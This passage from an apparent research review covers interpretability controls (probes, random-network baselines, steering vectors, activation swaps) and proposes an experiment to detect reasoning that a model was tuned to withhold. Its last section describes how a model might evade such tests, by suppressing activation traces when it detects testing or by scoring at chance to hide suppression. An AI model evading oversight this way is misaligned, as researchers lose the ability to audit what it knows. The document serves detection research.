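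A linear probe can also fail because the network encodes the information nonlinearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network in some cases where the linear probe had done poorly. The neural network generally did slightly worse, for example 0.525 against 0.560, so the restriction to linear probes did not cause the poor results in those cases.

### Random networks and ignorant models

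Interpretability methods can produce plausible results on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the analysis on many copies of the model with random weights. If k of B random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers.

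Random networks do well here because their activations still depend on the words. A probe can learn that "dreadful" usually appears in bad reviews even if the network only scrambles the word's vector. The comparison therefore measures what training added and does not show that the trained model lacks the information.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. A language model described the features, and the paper scored the descriptions by how well they predicted when each feature was active. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens,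 while those from the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens. A readable description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a concept.

Causal experiments need this control too. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of the activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on unfinished sentences. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They trained a flexible nonlinear map to find the algorithm's variables in the activations. The interventions then matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in randomly initialised language models. Such maps also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models,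 which cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers must therefore limit the map's complexity before treating a match as evidence.

A random network lacks every ability, so it is a crude comparison for a model that may be hiding one fact. A better comparison is an ignorant model, trained the same way but without the fact. Cywiński and colleagues came close to this comparison when they gave their auditor information from the original models, which had not learned the secrets. If steering or a verbaliser also produces the fact from an ignorant model, the fact must come from the method, the prompt or a guess.

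In preference tuning, the reference model normally has the information that tuning suppresses, so it cannot serve as a control without that information. A researcher could instead train one of two copies of a model on an invented fact, then apply the same preference tuning to both. The copy that was not trained on the fact would be the control.

### Controls for steering vectors

Almost any long enough vector will change a model's output, so researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this for a vector that encourages analogies in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Random vectors left one score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies reduced a second score from 3.22 to 2.41.

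Random vectors are an easy control to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely pushes along the directions the network uses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added two harder controls: vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. Across 109 settings, the real vectors increased the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random vectors and both harder controls had effects near zero. The paper notes that this does not make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour, and the hundreds of orthogonal code-writing vectors suggest the same.

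Testing a steering vector on unrelated prompts can show whether it changes the model's general habits. The analogy vector also increased the use of analogies in creative writing that did not call for them. *From Geometry to Behavior* treats this as evidence that the vector works as intended, since the text remained fluent. But the result does not show that the vector reveals suppressed content, because the unsteered model may not have been suppressing an analogy.

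Strong steering can also produce artefacts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts. At high strength, some of the vectors made the model write text in which 94% of the words were connectives, such as "So Therefore Then Let". A search that detected reasoning by counting words like "therefore" would have mistaken this text for reasoning. Random vectors did not produce such text, so beating a random control would not have ruled out the artefact.

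In another of its experiments, steering moved the text's activations by 0.21 standard deviations along the concept vector, but a judge found the texts the same in 95 to 98% of comparisons. Measuring success along the vector itself can therefore show an effect that readers would not notice. Researchers should test a range of steering strengths and judge the text separately. An effect that appears only when fluency collapses is poor evidence of hidden content. Fluency checks would still not detect an invented answer such as the diamond worth ten gold pieces.

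### Interventions through a dormant pathway

Interchange interventions may seem safer than steering because they use values from a real run. But copying only part of an activation can create a combination of values that never occurs in normal use. For a direction v of length one, the intervention replaces h_base with

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can mislead. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃. The paper calls h₁ disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and h₂ dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

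Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Direction copied | Hidden values after copying | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying along the last direction gives the expected answer, 5, without changing h₃. The inputs differ in h₁, and the intervention moves part of that difference into h₂, where it affects the output. A researcher could easily conclude that the network stores x along this direction, even though the network never uses it.

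Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained a direction to transfer information about which name came first, so that copying it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

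| What they copied | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| One trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Inside the MLP, copying one direction seemed to transfer the information, even though copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained. They also showed that a small change to a layer's weights can make a model state a new fact even if that layer never stored the original, so a successful edit is not evidence of where the original fact was stored.

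In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. The trained MLP directions changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a large shift in preference matters even when it does not change the answer.

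The reply also shows that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail the test. In the tiny network, this reduces the output for h₃ from 5 to 1.8, but only if the researcher leaves the shortened direction at less than length one. If the researcher rescales it to length one, h₃ and the misleading direction both give an output of 5. The test cannot separate the two in this network because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there, but the objection is a good reason not to rely on the test alone.

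Comparing the direction with the whole activation avoids this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the effects added exactly in GPT-2's MLP, the direction would contribute 47% and the rest of the activation about −55%, giving −8% for the whole.

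Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train the direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual objective, which kept rewarding a larger effect, changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the excess largely disappeared across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine had a larger effect than the whole activation, 141% against 124%. The same caution applies to steering vectors trained to change later layers as much as possible, because a very large effect may mostly reflect the training objective.

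### Artefacts, symptoms and controls

| Artefact | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learns the task | It also predicts random labels that follow a pattern | Control task; simpler probe |
| The probe reads the wording | A text classifier does as well, or misleading wording lowers accuracy | Classifier given all the text, including the model's own; identical text |
| The probe repeats the output | The output probabilities predict equally well | Predictor fitted to the output probabilities |
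| The prompt supplies the concept | Requesting and forbidding it give similar scores | Mention it for an unrelated reason, or never name it |
| A prominent feature replaces truth | Predictions follow something else, such as political leaning | Examples where that feature and truth disagree |
| The researcher picks a lucky layer or setting | The result shrinks on new data | Separate data for choosing and testing, or settings fixed beforehand |
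| A penalised probe misses information | The fit improves without the penalty | Whitened activations and least squares; artificial signal of known size |
| The method finds patterns in any network | Random networks give similar results | Many copies with random weights; limits on the probe or map |
| Steering disturbs the model generally | Control vectors work too, or unrelated answers change | Random and shuffled-label vectors; unrelated prompts |
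| Steering is too strong | The effect appears only as the text breaks down | Range of strengths; fluency checks |
| Steering or a verbaliser invents the answer | An ignorant model gives the same answer | Invented facts taught to only one copy of the model |
| An intervention uses a dormant pathway | One direction has a larger effect than the whole activation | Copy the whole activation; remove the disconnected part |

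## An experiment to tell hidden reasoning from an artefact

Researchers can often read information from a model's activations that the model does not act on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Yet the model declines to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely depend on whether a question is answerable. Some refusals of answerable questions may be sensible, because the model may not know the answer. Part of the probe's accuracy may also come from differences in wording, since the two kinds of question come from different sources.

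Steering towards such a signal often does little. In the clinical cases of *Interpretability without actionability*, Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 of 144 hazards, although a probe ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones almost perfectly. The most successful steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. The researchers built this vector from the same cases they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected 5 misses, while a random vector corrected 7. Strengthening 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder changed none of the verdicts.

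Copying activations from another run can have a much larger effect, but not in every model. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models questions with an unstated condition. For example, someone choosing whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has to drive, because the car must be there. Linear probes distinguished these questions from versions without the condition with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the last token's activation from a prompt that stated the condition into a run where it was implicit. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS.

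Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not use it in the decision. However, the paired scenarios differ in wording, and the probes may have detected that difference. The copied activation may have contained the finished answer as well as the condition, so Qwen's improvement does not show that its later layers reasoned from the condition.

### A successful transplant and a failed release

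*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) tested both finding unused information in a model and making the model use it. Its author fixed the success thresholds and the wording of each possible conclusion before collecting the data they applied to, and archived digital fingerprints of the files so that any later change could be detected. The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that judges cause and effect in small artificial worlds. On worlds unlike its training data, it represented the causal structure but did not use it in its answers.

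The author found where to intervene by copying middle-layer activations from runs in which the model used the structure into matching runs in which it did not. At the best site, this restored the missing behaviour in 88.9% of cases. Only 48 of 608 worlds met the conditions for the test, so the result covers a selected group. The method also needs a matching run in which the model already behaves correctly, which a researcher won't have for a question that nobody can answer.

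The next stage replaced those matching runs with a linear probe, used to decide when to intervene, and a vector to inject. On 40 calibration worlds, the probe fired on half the cases that needed help and on none of the validation cases that didn't. On new data, it fired on none of the 2,400 cases that needed help, so none of them received an injection. It also fired on about 7% of the cases that didn't need help, above the 2% limit. The author first recorded that the injection had disturbed the model without helping, and found the mistake only by checking the records of individual runs.

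Injecting a vector in every run also did not work well enough. The author fitted a line to the effects implied by the model's answers against the true effects. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

| Injection strength | Intercept | Slope | Intercept divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.824 | 0.46 |
| Half | 0.311 | 0.677 | 0.46 |
| Full | 0.264 | 0.572 | 0.46 |

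The target was an intercept of at most 0.08. The paper describes the falling intercept as partial movement in the right direction, but the last column suggests that the injection may only have made all the estimates smaller. Intercept and slope shrank by almost the same proportion, so the line crosses zero at a true effect of about −0.46 in every row, and a moderately harmful cause still looks beneficial on average. At full strength, the model gave the wrong sign in 21 of 27 worlds with a negative effect, compared with 25 without the injection.

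The transplants show that this network could use the structure, so its failure to respond to a steering vector was not evidence that the information was missing or unusable. The paper limits its negative conclusion to linear vectors at one site in one small model.

### Swapping the middle term

An interchange intervention can test whether a model reasons in steps if the researcher predicts a specific new answer. Take the earlier question about Warsaw, which a model can answer by going through Poland to the złoty. A second question, the donor, supplies another country: "On which continent is the country whose capital is Tokyo?" The procedure is:

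1. Check that the model answers both questions correctly, and that it knows the currencies of Poland and Japan.
2. Run the donor question and save the activations at the layer and token that represent Japan.
3. Write down the prediction, which is "yen".
4. Run the Warsaw question, replace the activations that represent Poland with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Record the answer without changing the prediction.

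If the model answers "yen", its later layers have probably looked up the currency of the new country. If it answers "Asia", the saved activations contained the donor's finished answer. If it answers "złoty", either the swap missed whatever the model was using or the model did not need the middle term. Any other answer suggests that the swap damaged the computation.

The donor prompt should ask for something other than a currency. Otherwise "yen" would be both the predicted answer and the donor's own, so copying a finished answer would look like reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) has this limitation, because the two prompts in each pair had different intermediate values but shared the last step. It studied a model that works through a series of vectors rather than words before answering. Swapping activations at the first three positions produced the donor's answer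 in 90.1%, 80.1% and 71.5% of cases, and the rate fell to 0.5% by the fifth latent step. The early effect makes it less likely that the swap copied a finished answer, but the design cannot rule that out.

The timing matters in ordinary models too. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the logit lens showed strong evidence of the middle term by layer 5, and the final answer became more likely only after that. A swap long after this point might come too late to affect the second step.

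A model may also solve a two-step task without computing the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens to look for this result in Llama 3 3B. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite clearly appeared before the Spanish answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even when the answer was correct. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result appeared.

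The same study shows why step 1 needs to include the complete question. Depending on the task, the model failed 20 to 100% of the two-step questions for which it could answer both steps separately. Testing a model on each fact separately therefore doesn't show that it can combine them.

Further swaps can test whether the procedure works. Replacing Poland with a representation of Poland from another question should leave the answer unchanged. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which studies written reasoning, adds three useful comparisons. The first changes a fact in the prompt's activations, which should change the answer. The second intervenes after the model has answered, which should have no effect. The third inserts an entity absent from the facts in the prompt, to check that an effect depends on the specific replacement.

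### Published swaps in current models

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has the most extensive results. The researchers found a direction for each token in the vocabulary by measuring how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to write that token, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts. This method, called the Jacobian lens, needs no labels, but the researchers still had to know which middle term to swap.

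They then swapped the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2). The swap gives (0.5, 3, 2), leaving the third number unchanged. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this kind of swap changed its answer from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer became the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between Haiku and the other two models is uncertain.

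One objection is that the "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". The researchers therefore compared swapping the middle term, the animal, with swapping the answer directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses the animal to find the number. If the swap had worked only because the "ant" direction contained part of the answer, it would have taken effect at the same depth as the answer swap.

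The researchers also built a vector for each middle term without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the term in different ways. The part of this vector that the lens could express explained only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part produced the predicted answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest produced it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the first part at its original value. An unsupervised method that looks for the greatest variation could therefore miss the part that affects the answer most.

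Replication has been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds the causal evidence persuasive and reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle term. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, whose representations may be closely related. The results for planned rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate either, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

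*Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) is consistent with the Anthropic results. It changed models' answers to multi-step problems by intervening on attention heads that represent the linking concept. But a positive result for one model and task does not show how another model solves a different task.

The strongest current models can combine more than two steps without writing them down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correct. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts that model's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare. In one question, Astra had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor an airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the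 question named the airport's city, Belgrade. Accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade by its position on the Danube, and to 20% when Astra also had to identify the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace.

The final answer was the same each time, so the falling accuracy suggests that Astra had to work through the added steps. But the percentages come from 20 to 50 samples per question, and the study did not intervene on Astra's activations, so it cannot show which intermediate results the model computed.

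### A proposed experiment with four models

The following experiment is a proposal and has not been published. Researchers would give a model facts to reason from, train it to withhold the result, and test whether an unsupervised method can recover reasoning that continues inside the model.

The facts concern 500 invented people, 25 in each of 20 real countries. Each prompt contains one person's name, then a table assigning a code word to each country, then a question about the code word for that person's country. If Velna Orsk lives in Peru and the table pairs Peru with "copper", the answer is "copper". Every table lists all 20 countries, so the prompt does not reveal where the person lives. The code words are in the prompt because models often fail to combine two invented facts they learned separately.

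| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Check whether the names or tables give away the answers |
| Open | Learns where the people live and answers code-word questions openly | Show that the model can do the task |
| Suppressed | The open model after preference tuning against stating the result | Test for hidden reasoning |
| Never taught | The same two stages of training, but with 500 different people | Show what the training and steering produce without the facts |

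In half of its training examples, the open model writes the country and then the code word, and in the rest it gives the code word immediately. Each person appears with only one table, so the model could memorise that person's code word. The researcher then tests the model with new tables, in which the person's country always has a different code word. If the model cannot answer these immediately, it has not learned to do the two steps without writing the country, and the researcher needs to vary the training more.

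Preference tuning then rewards the reply "withheld" over any reply that states the code word or the steps leading to it. The rejected replies should contain each of the 20 words equally often, whether right or wrong. If all the code words receive equal rewards and the tuning penalises divergence from the open model, the ideal tuned model keeps the open model's relative odds between the code words, as Li and colleagues found for equally rewarded answers in small networks. The right word may therefore still rank above the other 19, even though the model answers "withheld". The researcher can use this ranking to test for reasoning without steering.

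The researcher runs the unsupervised search on 100 of the people, five from each country. One option is to train 100 steering vectors to change later activations, then keep the one that most often makes the model name a word from the table. This criterion selects for answering at all, so it doesn't use the correct answers. The researcher fixes the vector, its sign, layer and strength, and the scoring rule before testing the model on the other 400 people with new tables. The researcher should also confirm from the records that the steering ran on every question, to avoid the silent failure in *Located but Not Releasable*.

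With 20 equally likely answers, guessing gives 5%, or 20 correct answers out of 400. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. A reasonable threshold is 33 correct answers, which is just over 8%. Guessing would reach it about 0.4% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would reach it in roughly nine experiments out of ten, so the test can detect a fairly weak effect.

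The threshold is valid only for a single vector. If the researcher tried ten unrelated vectors on the test questions and reported the best, guessing would reach 33 at least once almost 4% of the time. A model that always gave the same word or country would score only 5%, as long as the test uses every word and country equally often.

The swap uses the same people. For each country, the researcher averages the activations at the names of its five people in the search set. To replace Peru with Japan, the researcher subtracts Peru's average from the activation at Velna Orsk's name and adds Japan's. If the current table pairs Japan with "linen", the prediction changes from "copper" to "linen". This step uses country labels, but only after the unsupervised search has finished.

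The name comes before the table, so the activations at the name cannot contain the code word, and the swap cannot be copying the answer. Averaging over several people reduces the influence of any one person's other features. As a control, the researcher can swap the activations of two people from the same country, which should leave the code word unchanged.

Random damage would rarely produce the predicted word. If the swap changed 200 answers to random other words in the table, only about 11 would match the prediction. The open model's success rate is a better benchmark than 100%, because even the published swaps on Claude worked in at most 70% of the two-step questions. If the swap works in 60% of cases in the open model and 50% in the suppressed one, the suppressed model probably still uses much the same steps as the open one. If it fails in both, the researcher has not found a suitable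 place to intervene.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Steered answers with new tables | Steered answers after the country swap | Ranking of the code words without steering | Never-taught model with the same steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Right far more often than 5% | Change to the new country's word | Right far more often than 5%, and follows the swap | About 5% right |
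| Stored answers without reasoning | Mostly the word from the training table | Mostly unchanged | Word from the training table ranks high | About 5% right |
| Reasoning started by the steer | Right far more often than 5% | Change to the new country's word | About 5% right, with no response to the swap | About 5% right |
| Pure artefact | About 5% right, or no better than the never-taught model | No match with the prediction beyond chance | About 5% right | Similar to the suppressed model |

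Suppose the steered model gives the right word for 160 of the 400 people, and the never-taught model does so for 21. The result cannot come from memorised code words, because the tables are new. If the right word also ranks first for 150 people without steering, and the ranking follows the country swap, then the model was already doing both steps and steering only made it more likely to state the result.

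If the right word ranks first for only 24 people (6%) without steering, the result is less than one standard error above chance, and the steering may have started the reasoning. Alternatively, the suppressed model might have found the word but represented it in a way that does not affect the output.

To distinguish these cases, the researcher can intervene after the model should have finished looking up the code word. The researcher first finds the layer in the open model after which swapping the country no longer changes an immediate answer, because the model has already used the country. The researcher then searches for a second steering vector that acts only after that layer, again using the 100 people and no correct answers. If this late vector makes the suppressed model give the right words for the test people, the model had probably looked them up without help. If only the early vector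 works, it may have started the lookup, but the suppressed model might also do the lookup in a later layer than the open model does.

Different explanations can apply to different questions in the same model. It might have stored some answers, still reason about others and need steering for the rest. The researcher should therefore report each measure for all 400 people, including those who fail the initial checks, and count how often the model gives the right word, the training word or another word.

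### Hidden reasoning that the test would miss

A backup pathway can preserve the original answer after a swap. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the concept of Spanish for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently used information about the language that the swap had not changed. In the proposed experiment, swapping the country at several tokens and layers together might block such a pathway, but it would also increase the risk of damaging the model.

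If the model encodes the country nonlinearly, both the steering vector and the averages used for the country swap could fail. The transplants in *Located but Not Releasable* worked where adding a vector did not, so the researcher should also try copying whole activations from people in another country. A positive result would be less specific to the country, since a whole activation also carries the person's identity and any other facts about them. Comparing copies from people in the same country with copies from people in different countries would show how much of the effect depends on the country.

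The computation may also be spread over too many places for one swap to have much effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how suggestions in a prompt affect a model's reasoning. The researchers copied activations at two groups of tokens that appeared important, the question and filler words in the reply. Copying both recovered only 16.2% of the effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A swap that rarely changes the answer may therefore have reached only a small part of the mechanism.

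Reasoning also does not have to move through the layers in the order a person would write it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that models recall facts from several steps with varying probability, then extract the answer from those facts. If so, evidence of the final answer could appear before clear evidence of the middle term. The late steering test relies on a more orderly sequence and could misclassify such a model.

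The hardest case is a model that resists elicitation, which might give a wrong code word under steering or reduce the trace of the country when it detects a test. Models have some control over such traces. When the Anthropic researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in its activations less often than when they told it to think about the concept. It still appeared more often than when they gave neither instruction, so Claude's control was incomplete.

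Deliberate avoidance can push a model's score below chance, because the model has to identify the right word to avoid it consistently. Guessing would produce 8 or fewer correct answers out of 400 only about 0.2% of the time. A score that low would be evidence of suppressed information, provided that the model was not just repeating words from the training tables. However, a model could keep its score from revealing suppression by answering correctly 5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

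Finally, the researcher could briefly train copies of the suppressed and never-taught models to state the code words for 100 people, then test them on the other 400. If only the copy of the suppressed model succeeded, it must have kept the facts about where the other people live. This would show that the elicitation method had missed information, but not that the model had been reasoning with it before this training, because the training might have restarted the reasoning.
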